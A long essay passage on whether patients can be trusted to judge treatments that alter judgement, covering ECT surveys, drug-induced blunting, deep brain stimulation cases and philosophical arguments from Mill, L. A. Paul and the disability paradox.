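*A Survey of 1144 ECT Recipients, Family Members and Friends* (Read, Johnstone and colleagues, 2025) reports answers to an online survey run from January to September 2024. The respondents were 858 people who had received ECT and 286 relatives and friends. Unlike the clinics' surveys, this one let people say that ECT had made things worse. The table leaves out those who reported no change.

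| Effect of ECT on | Recipients: better, worse | Relatives and friends: better, worse |
|---|---|---|
| The problem it was meant to treat | 45%, 37% | 45%, 42% |
| Mood | 41%, 29% | 42%, 34% |
| Suicidal feelings | 33%, 19% | 35%, 19% |
| Quality of life | 29%, 62% | 32%, 61% |

More recipients said that ECT had improved the original problem than said it had worsened it, but twice as many said their quality of life had worsened as said it had improved. Someone whose depression has lifted but who has lost a job and ten years of memories could reasonably give both answers.

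The percentages are weak evidence about ECT patients in general, because people chose whether to take part. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to survey of electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) recipients*, three psychiatrists criticised another paper based on the same survey. George Kirov, who runs an ECT clinic in Cardiff, pointed out that Read had repeatedly advertised the survey to more than 12,000 followers on X, many of them presumably opposed to ECT. Declan McLoughlin objected that the respondents were a tiny fraction of everyone who has had ECT. The small fraction matters less than the self-selection, since a thousand people chosen at random can represent millions. Kirov declared royalties from two books on ECT, McLoughlin declared speaking fees from a company that makes ECT machines, and Read declared paid work as an expert witness in lawsuits over ECT.

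Read and colleagues acknowledge that their publicity may have attracted unhappy patients, though they say their posts often stressed that all experiences were welcome. They add that some of the worst outcomes would also be missing, because people who had killed themselves or suffered severe cognitive damage could not respond. They are right, but nobody knows how large either bias is.

Fairly small differences in response rates can produce very different survey results. Suppose ECT helps 600 of 1,000 patients. If 5% of those it helped and 10% of the others answer an online survey, 30 people will say that ECT helped and 40 will say it didn't, so the survey will report that it helped 43%. If a clinic hands out forms and gets them back from half of those it helped and a quarter of the others, 300 will say that ECT helped and 100 will say it didn't, which raises the figure to 75%. The real figures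 are close to these. In the online survey, 45% said that the problem had improved, while 77% of the 202 patients who returned questionnaires to Britain's ECT accreditation service said that ECT had helped them.

Harrop and colleagues, who examined the relatives' and friends' answers more closely, argue that their similarity to the patients' answers supports what the patients said, and that relatives cannot be confusing the effects of ECT with the effects of their own depression. The similarity is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers compared the totals for two groups that had responded to the same publicity. They did not pair each patient's account with a relative's account of the same treatment, which Stengel had done with lobotomy patients. Two groups drawn from the same critical audience would tend to agree even if patients and their own families did not. Relatives can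 also attribute a patient's forgetfulness to ECT when depression or ageing caused it.

Recipients' descriptions of particular losses are more convincing. When asked for examples of events they had forgotten, they mentioned the birth of a child, a father's death and a family wedding. A husband who was at the wedding can tell whether his wife remembers it. About 73% of relatives and friends said that the recipient's memory for the past had got worse, compared with 80% of recipients. If ECT commonly made patients unaware of their memory loss, relatives should have reported more of it than patients did. The survey therefore provides no evidence of unawareness like that seen after lobotomy, although patients who were unaware of any harm would have had less reason to answer.

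### Breggin's theory of spellbinding

ECT's defenders sometimes discount patients' complaints, whereas Peter Breggin discounts favourable reports from patients taking psychiatric drugs. In *Intoxication Anosognosia* (2006), he argues that patients under "medication spellbinding" underestimate how much a drug has impaired them, fail to connect the impairment with the drug and often feel better than ever. In extreme cases, he says, they become violent or suicidal. Breggin compares this to drunkenness, but thinks drinkers are more likely to realise what is happening, because alcohol wears off quickly and everyone recognises slurred speech.

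His evidence is several dozen cases, most of which he assessed for court proceedings. One man with no criminal record started taking Prozac, an antidepressant, and Xanax, a tranquilliser, before beginning a new job. He decided it would be fun to imitate the hero of the film *The Saint*, and robbed his wife's bank, his mother's bank and his local pharmacy in a minimal disguise. Before one robbery he chatted outside with a passer-by about his vintage car. After his arrest he was mostly worried about missing a business appointment, and he did not seem to understand why others were so concerned until the drugs wore off.

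This man's judgement had plainly failed, and the court found him not guilty by reason of insanity. But the case can't show how often drugs impair judgement. Breggin usually accepted legal cases only if the person had no history of similar behaviour, and someone who felt strange on Prozac and threw the pills away would have had no reason to hire him. He still concludes that spellbinding probably affects most people who take psychoactive drugs, including most psychiatric patients.

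He also believes that all psychiatric drugs work by disabling the brain, and that doctors or patients then mistake the disability for improvement. On this theory, a patient who dislikes a drug has noticed the harm and one who likes it is too impaired to notice, so nothing a patient says could count against it.

That also means patients' praise can't support it. Suppose 90% of people a drug had spellbound would praise it, and 90% of people it had really helped would too. Hearing someone praise the drug would then leave the odds between the two explanations unchanged. To decide between them, we need evidence that would look different if the drug had helped.

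Breggin cites clinical trials in which people on psychiatric drugs had more adverse mental effects than people on placebo. But researchers usually learn about these effects by asking the participants, so most of the trial evidence comes from people who noticed the effects. Mania is a better example for him, because manic people often believe they are doing brilliantly while others can see that they are not.

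### Indifference on chlorpromazine

Chlorpromazine, the drug that helped displace lobotomy, first interested psychiatrists partly because of the indifference it caused. The French naval surgeon Henri Laborit used it in surgery in the early 1950s and noticed that patients became calm and detached. In 1952 Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker gave it to psychiatric patients at Sainte-Anne hospital in Paris. They described a typical patient as sitting motionless, answering slowly in an indifferent tone, and rarely asking questions or expressing wishes. The patient's intellect seemed unimpaired. They considered this emotional neutrality part of the drug's effect.

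This is close to what Breggin describes, and it resembles the loss of initiative after lobotomy. A patient who no longer expresses wishes is unlikely to ask for a different drug. But Delay and Deniker also wrote that patients were usually aware of having improved, which could have been true. A man who still hears voices but is no longer terrified of them has gained something, even if the drug has also made him care less about his family.

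Some evidence of benefit doesn't depend on patients' opinions. Leucht and colleagues (2012) pooled trials in which people with schizophrenia either stayed on antipsychotics, the drug family that includes chlorpromazine, or switched to placebo. Within a year, 10% of those on the drugs and 26% of those on placebo had returned to hospital. Because the placebo groups had come off a drug, withdrawal might explain some of the difference. Readmission also reflects how well other people tolerate the patient, as discharge did after lobotomy. Even so, the figures are hard to explain if the drugs only make people content with their condition.

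People can also notice the indifference while it is happening. In 1977 Belmaker and Wald reported that two researchers felt slow and intensely restless within ten minutes of a single injection of haloperidol, another antipsychotic. Both complained that their will was paralysed, and that they could do household tasks if told to but not on their own initiative. This shows that people can lose initiative on a drug and still notice the loss. But both researchers were healthy and knew what they had taken, so we can't infer from their experience how a patient feels after years of treatment.

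Patients on these drugs can refuse them too. In an American trial published in 2005, Lieberman and colleagues followed nearly 1,500 people with schizophrenia for up to 18 months. About three quarters stopped taking the first drug they were given, most often by their own choice. They may have had many reasons besides feeling numb, including weight gain. But Breggin says that, at their most extreme, these drugs leave people robotic and unable to think or act for themselves, and that can't be a good description of most patients in the trial.

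### Emotional blunting on antidepressants

Many people who take antidepressants report *emotional blunting*, a weakening of both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Goodwin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 669 people taking antidepressants for depression, and 46% reported it. Read, Cartwright and Gibson (2014) surveyed 1,829 New Zealanders who had taken antidepressants, and 60% said they had felt emotionally numb, while 39% said they had cared less about other people.

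These rates don't show how much blunting the drugs cause. The New Zealanders were volunteers, and depression can also leave people numb. In Goodwin's survey, people who were more depressed reported more blunting, so some of it may have been a symptom of depression that the drug failed to relieve.

Experiments on healthy people avoid this confusion. McCabe and colleagues (2010) gave volunteers an antidepressant or a placebo for a week, then scanned their brains while they tasted chocolate or something unpleasant. Citalopram, one of the SSRIs (the most commonly prescribed type of antidepressant), reduced the brain's response to both. Langley and colleagues (2023) gave 66 volunteers either escitalopram, a closely related drug, or a placebo for at least three weeks. The volunteers had to learn by trial and error which of two options was usually rewarded. Those on the drug responded less to the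 feedback, although they did no worse on tests of attention and memory. Both results fit the idea that the drugs weaken the effect of good and bad outcomes, though neither experiment measured blunted feelings in daily life.

Blunting could therefore distort a patient's judgment of an antidepressant. Someone who no longer minds a failing marriage may credit the drug with solving a problem it has only made easier to ignore. But patients can notice the blunting, and the survey figures come from their reports. In interviews that Price, Cole and Goodwin published in 2009, people taking SSRIs described feeling less joy and less sadness, and caring less about things that used to matter to them. Some welcomed this as a relief from overwhelming distress, while others found it so unpleasant that they considered stopping the drug or did stop.

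Breggin concedes that many people sense when a drug is impairing them and stop taking it. This limits spellbinding to some patients, which makes the claim much more plausible and means it could be tested. He says he has often met patients who had taken antidepressants for years without realising that their emotions were numb. A survey of users would miss such patients, so the true rate of blunting could be higher than 46%. If such patients are common, partners should report more blunting than patients do, and many patients should recognise it only after slowly coming off the drug.

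### When it is fair to doubt a patient's judgement

A claim that a treatment has impaired a patient's judgement should rest on evidence other than the patient's opinion of the treatment. In the bank robber's case, witnesses could see how reckless he was. Tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that antipsychotics can cause, provides another example. Breggin notes that many patients can see the twitches in other people but not in themselves, and an examiner can see the movements whatever the patient thinks of the drug. The unawareness is real, though it could come partly from schizophrenia or from living in an institution.

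Without this rule, any patient's opinion could be dismissed with one of two opposite arguments. Breggin could say that people who keep taking an antipsychotic are spellbound, and a psychiatrist could say that people who stop lack insight into their illness. Each will sometimes be right. If a man stops his pills because he believes the pharmacist is poisoning him, others can check that reason. A man who stops because he has gained 20 kilograms and feels nothing when his children visit has a good reason, and it would be a mistake to call it a lack of insight, even if he later relapses.

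In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 similarly forbids treating people as unable to make a decision merely because they make an unwise one.

The impairment must also affect the patient's ability to answer the particular question. ECT can erase memories of the weeks around the treatment, so a patient who says nobody warned her of the risks may have forgotten the conversation. *Recipients' experience with information provision for electroconvulsive therapy (ECT)*, a Norwegian interview study, accepts that this could explain some of these complaints, but warns against automatically discrediting people's accounts. A signed form or a relative who was present could help establish what the doctor said. But the memory loss is no reason to doubt her when she says she can't remember her wedding.

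## Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a stimulator in the chest, which sends out a weak current. *Losing Meaning* explains that a remote control can adjust the current or switch it off. The same patient can therefore judge the treatment with and without its effects, sometimes within minutes. Lobotomy patients could not make this comparison because the operation was irreversible.

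In May 2003 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano tested an electrode in the brain of a woman with severe depression and told her to report anything she noticed. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, reports that she felt nothing at first. When they moved the current half a millimetre higher, she asked whether they were doing something to her. She described a sudden great calm, like seeing the first shoots of spring after a long winter. The feeling vanished when they switched the current off.

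This woman noticed the change before anyone told her, so expectation probably doesn't explain it. But most patients know when their stimulator is on, and their hopes may affect what they report. *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) cites a trial in severe depression in which three of the 15 patients given real stimulation had responded after 16 weeks, compared with two of the 14 given sham stimulation. Another trial, with 16 patients, did find a difference between real and sham stimulation.

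Surgeons use deep brain stimulation most often for Parkinson's disease, which makes people stiff, shaky and slow. According to *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation*, controlled trials support this use. A main target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure that helps control movement. Stimulation for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is more experimental.

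### A choice made with the current off

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch patient with advanced Parkinson's disease who had had electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus for three years. Stimulation allowed him to move about and look after himself, but it had also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When the doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement came back, but he could not get out of bed.

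No stimulation setting left him both lucid and mobile. Leentjens (2017) later explained that the gap between too little current and too much had narrowed as the disease advanced. The doctors could offer him a nursing home, where he would be lucid but severely disabled, or a long-stay psychiatric ward, where he would be mobile but manic. They considered him competent to decide only when he was not being stimulated, so they asked him then. He chose stimulation and the ward, and the doctors had him legally committed, as he wished.

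He made this choice with the stimulator off, when he was not manic, so the mania cannot have caused it. The doctors would have learned much less from the same answer with the stimulator on, since manic people often want to stay manic. Doctors could not get a comparable answer from Pippard's elated lobotomy patients, because they had no way to return those patients to a sober state.

However, the man said only that he preferred being manic on a ward to lying in bed, not that mania was good for him. The ward also reduced the harm mania would do him, because staff could stop him running up more debts. And he had to rely on his memory of the stimulated state, which he may have remembered as more pleasant than it was.

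The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the patient might have felt more authentic when stimulated and found his unstimulated life alienating. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative, because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation rather than on anything he said. His wish to get out of bed seems enough to explain his choice.

Once the stimulator was on again, the doctors would no longer consider him competent to withdraw his consent. If he later protested about the ward, they could find out whether he meant it only by switching the stimulator off, which would leave him bedridden again, and repeating the question.

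### A patient who wanted to be a little happier

A German man of 33 had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe OCD and anxiety. The treatment had worked fairly well. When his battery needed replacing, he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus gives the results:

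| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which put him near normal on both scales and would spare the battery. The next day, before going home, he said he felt fine but asked for more current, because he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and told him that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. The patient gave in, but after a while he stopped coming to his check-ups.

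His request can't simply be dismissed as euphoria, because he made it at 3 volts, when his mood was ordinary, and at 5 volts he had recognised that the feeling was excessive. But he had tried 4 volts only briefly and was asking to live on a higher setting for weeks. He might have come to want the stimulation more than he enjoyed it. Neither he nor Synofzik knew how he would sleep, spend money or treat other people after a month.

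Synofzik and two colleagues argued that doctors need not raise stimulation above established therapeutic levels at a patient's request, since patients don't decide how to set a heart pacemaker. The comparison is weak because a cardiologist can read a heart rhythm from a recording, but Synofzik had found the right voltage by asking the patient how he felt. He had trusted the patient's ratings when choosing 3 volts, so he needed some other reason to distrust the request for more.

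The doctor also had other reasons to refuse. Mania is a familiar side effect of stimulation for OCD, as de Haan and colleagues note, and there was no evidence that a permanently raised mood would benefit the patient. Synofzik and his colleagues did not think that raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily unethical. Both men might have learned more from trying a slightly higher setting for a week, with a relative watching and a date set for turning it back down, than they did from the refusal.

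Specialists disagree about how risky it is to stimulate the reward system. Mayberg, who targets a different area, predicts that patients who receive such stimulation will demand more and more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, one of Synofzik's two co-authors, says his group has never seen even mild mania in patients stimulated in another part of that system, the medial forebrain bundle. Too much current there made them feel as though they had drunk too much coffee.

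### Heath's experiments

Some earlier patients controlled the current themselves. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in psychiatric patients in 1950. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) reports that the programme lasted three decades and involved about 100 people. Press and professional accounts almost always praised it until the early 1970s.

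In 1970 Heath used brain stimulation to try to make a gay man heterosexual. The man, whom Heath called B-19, was 24 and had epilepsy, depression and a history of drug use. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath showed him a pornographic film and later paid a prostitute to have sex with him while researchers stimulated his brain and recorded its activity from the next room.

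The experiment abused a vulnerable man who was in no position to refuse freely and had no illness for it to cure. Heath claimed success and said that B-19 later had a ten-month affair with a married woman, but a later review of Heath's work casts doubt on this. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into the data. B-19's reports are also suspect, because he had good reason to tell Heath what Heath wanted to hear.

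Heath also gave B-19 a device with buttons that stimulated different parts of his brain. In one three-hour session, B-19 stimulated his septal region, which researchers had linked to pleasure, 1,200 times. In another session he did so 1,500 times. He reported pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested whenever the researchers took the device away.

The method came from experiments on rats and other animals, in which researchers took frequent pressing as a sign of reward. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes a 1963 study in which Heath's group gave a man a lever and a button and kept changing which of his electrodes these controls activated. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, which covers two of Heath's early patients, concludes that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. So B-19's 1,500 presses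 do not by themselves show that he enjoyed the current.

### The woman who asked her family to take the control away

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her right thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself, and soon found that it produced erotic sensations. They were strongest when she kept the current high and added short bursts at full power, though they never led to orgasm.

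Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes at length a report on a woman who, at the worst point, stimulated herself with her brain implant all day. She neglected her family, stopped washing, tampered with the device to get more current, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She continued despite several episodes of racing heartbeat. Over two years she also became anxious, felt detached from herself, and ended up doing almost nothing else.

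While she had the stimulator, she sometimes begged for someone to limit her access to it, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. If people always judged better when a treatment's effect was absent, we might expect the opposite. Craving seems to have distorted her judgement when the stimulation was off at least as much as the current did when it was on.

Her family could see the ulcer and the lost days, and they eventually pressed her to get help. They did not need to decide which of her requests expressed her real wishes.

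### What relatives notice

Few patients with Parkinson's disease become so obviously manic or compulsive. A subtler worry is that stimulation makes patients slightly more impulsive and slightly less aware of their impulsiveness. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2015), Pham, Solbakk and colleagues followed 40 patients in Oslo from before surgery until three months after. The patients' movement improved greatly, and they needed about half as much medication.

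Relatives thought the patients had become less likely to think before acting. The average score relatives gave patients for lack of forethought rose from 20.8 to 24.5, a statistically significant change. The average score patients gave themselves rose from 22.2 to 23.5, which could have been due to chance. Pham and colleagues suggest that patients may have become less able to notice changes in their own behaviour.

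The figures support this only weakly. Just 20 patients and 17 relatives completed the forethought ratings both times. Patients at first rated themselves more harshly than their relatives did, but both averages then moved in the same direction and ended up one point apart. Patients also reported on another questionnaire that they had become less persistent, so they had noticed some unwelcome changes. The researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and they had no control group of patients treated only with drugs.

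*Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes* offers better evidence of unawareness. Before surgery, patients, caregivers and clinicians gave similar ratings of the patient's personality and clarity of speech. Afterwards, caregivers and clinicians reported a significant worsening, but patients did not. Families saw more apathy and disinhibition than the patients saw in themselves. Exaggeration by exhausted or resentful caregivers would not explain why clinicians also noticed a decline.

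Other studies found more agreement. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, 49 patients named the characteristics they most feared losing. After surgery, both the patients and their care partners reported that these characteristics had become stronger. In *Triple perspective* (2025), patients, caregivers and neurologists all rated the results favourably six months after surgery, although they saw more physical than psychological benefit.

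In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 patients with stimulators, and a close relative of each, to look back on how the patient had changed. Twelve patients and 13 relatives said the patient had become less outgoing. Eleven patients and 14 relatives reported more anxiety and emotional instability. The two groups differed significantly only on agreeableness. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, whereas relatives were more likely to report a decline.

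Patients who report being more anxious and withdrawn can recognize at least some changes in themselves. They may have particular trouble judging their agreeableness because it depends on how they affect others, which other people can see more easily. The relatives could also be wrong, since years of caregiving may wear them down and make an unchanged patient seem less kind. Most of the patients had lived with the stimulator for at least three years, so both groups were relying on old memories, and Parkinson's disease had progressed in the meantime.

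Many patients notice a change without help. De Haan and colleagues cite a study by Schüpbach and colleagues in which 19 of 29 people with Parkinson's disease felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. One said, "I don't feel like myself anymore".

### Feeling more like oneself

De Haan's team heard a very different account from 18 OCD patients in Amsterdam, interviewed between six months and seven and a half years after surgery. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged as people, and one felt less herself. The team chose patients for the variety of their experiences, and therapists recommended some who could describe theirs well, so these proportions may not hold for patients in general.

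Compulsions can take up almost all of a person's waking life, so relief from them can understandably feel like getting oneself back. Some patients also had independent support for this feeling. One man's older sister told him she could see the cheerful, mischievous boy she remembered from before his illness.

"Adrian", as the researchers call him, is a harder case. He had lost about 95% of his compulsions and enjoyed parties he used to avoid. He believed he was now the man he would have been if he had not developed OCD at 13. His wife was glad the compulsions had eased but felt that "This is not the man I married". She said he talked to strangers in shops, did not notice when he annoyed people and told friends all about brain stimulation without asking about their lives. The doctors tried other stimulation settings, but the compulsions returned immediately.

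Adrian's wife was probably a better witness than he was to how other people reacted to him, because she said he missed their signals. But she couldn't say whether he had become his true self, since he already had OCD when they married and she had never known him as an adult without it. Adrian didn't have much of a life before the illness to check his belief against either. He pointed out that he now did things his father used to do, which is suggestive but could fit many different stories about who he really was.

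Feeling like oneself is also different from liking the result. "Janet" had lost most of her symptoms, but she could no longer concentrate on a magazine, cared less about other people and had lost friends by speaking her mind. She disliked much of this, yet thought it was who she really was. Her complaints show that stimulation had not made her approve of everything it did.

Another woman found that she wanted sex all the time, and felt as though someone else were standing next to her wanting it. She recognised this as an unwanted effect while the stimulation was still causing it, and it went away when her therapist changed the settings. She was also the one patient who felt less herself overall, mainly because she had become short-tempered. A therapist who had known her since she was 15 confirmed that this was new.

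### Is the patient a better judge with the stimulator off?

Leentjens's patient could probably judge his treatment better with the stimulator off, since mania damages the ability to weigh risks and his doctors found that he could reason well without the current. But Parkinson's disease can itself impair judgement. Almost a quarter of patients already have mild cognitive impairment when they are diagnosed, according to *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation*. *Access to device-aided therapies in advanced Parkinson's disease* cites a Dutch study that found no impairment in medical decision-making among patients without dementia, but they were fairly young and had had the disease for only five years on average. People who need surgery usually have more advanced disease.

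Switching off the current also does not return patients to their condition before surgery. Pham's patients had cut their medication by about half, so without stimulation they might well have moved worse than before the operation. An hour without stimulation would therefore mislead a patient about how much the implant helps. For a fair comparison, doctors would have to restore the old medication and allow for several years of advancing disease.

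When the stimulator is switched off, OCD compulsions can return within minutes. Adrian would very likely have asked to have it turned back on, and relief from compulsions is a good reason to want that. But someone overwhelmed by anxiety would struggle to consider whether he has been ignoring his wife at parties. He might judge that better with the stimulator on, if she told him about a particular evening and he was willing to listen.

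Severe depression may further impair judgement in the off state, since it can convince people that nothing will help or that they don't deserve help. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* considers whether stimulation can restore such a person's autonomy as well as undermine it. If stimulation lifts the depression without causing mania, the patient's judgement may well be more trustworthy with the device on than off.

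Doctors can sometimes learn what the stimulation is doing without relying on the patient's opinion in either state. The same paper describes a 64-year-old man who attacked staff and his family two days after surgery, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation, which suggested that the implant was causing it. The doctors eventually controlled it with an antipsychotic drug.

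## What the cases share and how a changed judgement can be tested

The treatments differ in which faculty they alter, whether it recovers and who notices the change.

| Treatment | Faculty altered | Does it recover? | Who noticed | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobotomy for mental illness | Concern, initiative, self-awareness | No | Mostly relatives | 42% of patients and 40% of matched controls were out of hospital |
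| Cingulotomy for pain | Concern about pain, initiative | Not within a year | Researchers | Patients made fewer unprompted remarks than controls |
| Twilight sleep | Memory of the birth | New memories form again, but the birth stays lost | Doctors and nurses | Women screamed and thrashed, and some babies were slow to breathe |
| Sleeping pills | Alertness, perception of sleep | Yes | Good sleepers more than regular users | Regular users reported 114 extra minutes of sleep and gained 29 |
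| Cocaine and opioids | Wanting | Slowly, sometimes over years | Often the users | Opioids did no more for back and joint pain than other drugs, but prescribed heroin helped some long-term users |
| ECT | Memory | New learning does, but some old memories stay lost | Patients | Tests confirmed lost personal memories, and depression improved more than with a dummy treatment |
| Antidepressants | Strength of feelings | Probably, after stopping | Many patients | Citalopram weakened healthy volunteers' brain response to chocolate |
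| Deep brain stimulation | Mood, restraint, self-awareness | Often, with less current | Some patients, more often families | One man's aggression varied with the current |
| Adderall | Confidence in one's own work | Yes | Only the researchers | No overall improvement on 13 measures |

Few of these treatments made patients obviously unfit to speak. Rylander's lobotomy patients could seem quite normal in the consulting room, and Mrs Carmody lectured about a birth she could not remember. Most of the treatments weakened one part of judgement and left the rest working, so listeners had little sign that anything was missing.

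Lobotomy did the most damage to patients' testimony. It reduced their concern and their awareness of having changed, it took away the initiative they needed to complain, and surgeons could not undo it. A woman who had had twilight sleep could soon reason normally but did not remember the birth. Addictive drugs affected what people chose more than what they said. Heroin users in Vancouver gave believable accounts of how they lived, while Fischman's cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose they insisted was a placebo. ECT patients lost memories and complained about it, probably in part because a husband or a photograph album kept reminding them of what they had forgotten.

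Doctors therefore need to look for better evidence in a different place for each intervention. After a lobotomy, they should ask the family. With an addictive drug, they will learn more from the patient's account of the past month than from eagerness for the next dose. If a drug blocks memory, someone has to ask the patient during the procedure.

### Judges who have tried both

People who have been through a change may understand it better than anyone who hasn't. For example, a doctor who has never been psychotic can only guess what a patient gained when the voices stopped.

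John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all who have experienced both decidedly prefer it. He thought that only people who have felt two pains can judge which is worse. If those with experience of both disagree, the majority decides. Mill held that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that a fool who disagrees knows only one side of the question.

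Mill's test also requires the judges to be "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" both pleasures. Without this condition, a patient who has spent ten years in terror and two years in calm after a lobotomy would seem to outrank both the surgeon and the family. Mill needed it to explain why many people who begin life with enthusiasm for everything noble later sink into indolence and selfishness, although they have known both kinds of pleasure. He thought their capacity for the higher pleasures had died from lack of use, so they took the only pleasures they could still enjoy rather than choosing the lower over the higher. A lobotomy patient who once loved her children intensely and no longer can is in the same position.

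Mill also distinguished happiness from contentment, since a being with little capacity for enjoyment is the easiest to satisfy. The mother whose daughter called her "a pretty reliable dishwasher" may have been content because chores, snacks and an early bedtime met every want she had left.

Mill's condition is easy to abuse. He doubted that anyone who had kept both capacities ever calmly preferred the lower pleasure. If preferring the lower pleasure counts as proof that someone has lost the higher capacity, nobody could show that Mill was wrong. Breggin's theory of spellbinding has the same fault. Evidence that a mother has lost her capacity for affection must therefore come from something other than her opinion of the operation, such as whether she still notices when a child is upset.

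Some treatments may have no competent judges, because untreated people don't know what the treated state is like and treated people may no longer be able to appreciate the old one. A majority vote won't help if the treatment has changed everyone in the same direction. Mill's test works better for reversible changes, because someone who has moved between the two states several times can compare them while the memory is fresh.

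### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have learned in any other way and also changes what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. Nobody can know beforehand what it is like, and afterwards the person may have different goals. It is therefore hard to say whether the earlier or the later verdict should count, since the person who knows what the experience is like may no longer want what they wanted before it.

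Besides their vampire example, Paul and Healy describe a realistic case. Researchers randomly assign some students to an introductory economics course, and those students become more selfish. Many say that their earlier lives were full of irrational decisions and that they would never go back. The course may have indoctrinated them, or it may have given them the tools to make choices they had always wanted to make.

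Researchers could measure every student's selfishness beforehand and randomise separately within the selfish, average and unselfish groups. This would show which students the course affects most, but not whether it replaced their preferences or revealed preferences they already had. The students' own accounts wouldn't answer that question either. An indoctrinated student would also praise the course, and a student who claims to have become a different person may only be embarrassed about earlier foolishness.

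"Adrian", whose OCD improved with deep brain stimulation, is a medical version of this case. He thought the stimulation had brought out his true self, while his wife thought it had made him a different man. His compulsions returned at other settings, which shows that the stimulation was controlling them, but this is consistent with both views of who he had become.

Paul and Healy accept that testimony is still informative, for example as a warning that a treatment may have changed what people want. Their argument is strongest when the dispute is only about whether someone's new preferences are really their own, and weaker when a treatment does something the patient wanted both before and after it. Adrian had wanted to be rid of his compulsions all along, and his wife was glad they had eased, so they could agree on that benefit without agreeing about his true self.

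### The disability paradox

Outsiders can badly misjudge other people's lives. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) reported interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have thought their daily lives undesirable. Whether people rated their lives highly or poorly, their quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on good relationships with others.

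Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, gives a more dramatic comparison. Among people paralysed by injuries high in the spine, 86% rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17% of emergency staff thought their own would be after such an injury. Gill helped compile these figures for Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide and had a reason to choose striking ones. Still, the gap is very large, and emergency staff are among the first people a newly paralysed patient meets.

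Fear may explain part of it. Health economists often ask members of the public to imagine being blind and to say how many years of life they would give up to have perfect health instead. Kahneman (2008) argued that this question measures fear. A sighted person presumably imagines the shock of losing their sight rather than an ordinary day five years later, when a blind person is thinking about other things.

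Patients don't rate every condition more kindly than outsiders do. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people with pain rated it as worse than people without pain did. The researchers had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign, so outsiders can easily underestimate it. If living with a condition just lowered people's standards, pain patients should have given the kinder ratings.

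Even people who have lived with an intervention and then had it reversed can disagree about it with people who are still living with it. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 people who had had a colostomy, an operation that makes the bowel empty through an opening in the abdomen. Surgeons had since restored normal bowel function in 100 of them. These former patients rated life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as 567 members of the public did.

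The former patients look like Mill's competent judges, yet they agreed with people who had never had a colostomy. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients misremembered life with a colostomy and relied on a theory of how bad it must have been. Perhaps the current patients were also making the best of something they could not change. A colostomy does not affect the brain, so people can disagree this much without any damage to their judgement.

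Marsh (2019), in *What’s Wrong with “You Say You’re Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, thinks a deaf woman's experience is very good evidence that she is happy and values being deaf. It is weaker evidence that she would be no better off if she could hear, especially if she has never heard anything. It is weakest as evidence that disabled people in general are no worse off, because disabled people disagree with one another.

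Marsh gives examples of the disagreement. Ellen Painter Dollar, who has brittle bones, says she hates her disability but not her life. In a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, even though the survey's title mentions a "happy majority". A person can apparently be happy from day to day and still not want doctors to prolong their life.

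Patients make different kinds of claim about treatments. "I feel calm" describes an experience, while "The operation helped me" compares the patient's life with how it would have gone without the operation, so even a patient with perfect judgement could get it wrong. A grateful patient who recommends the operation to others has even weaker grounds for doing so.

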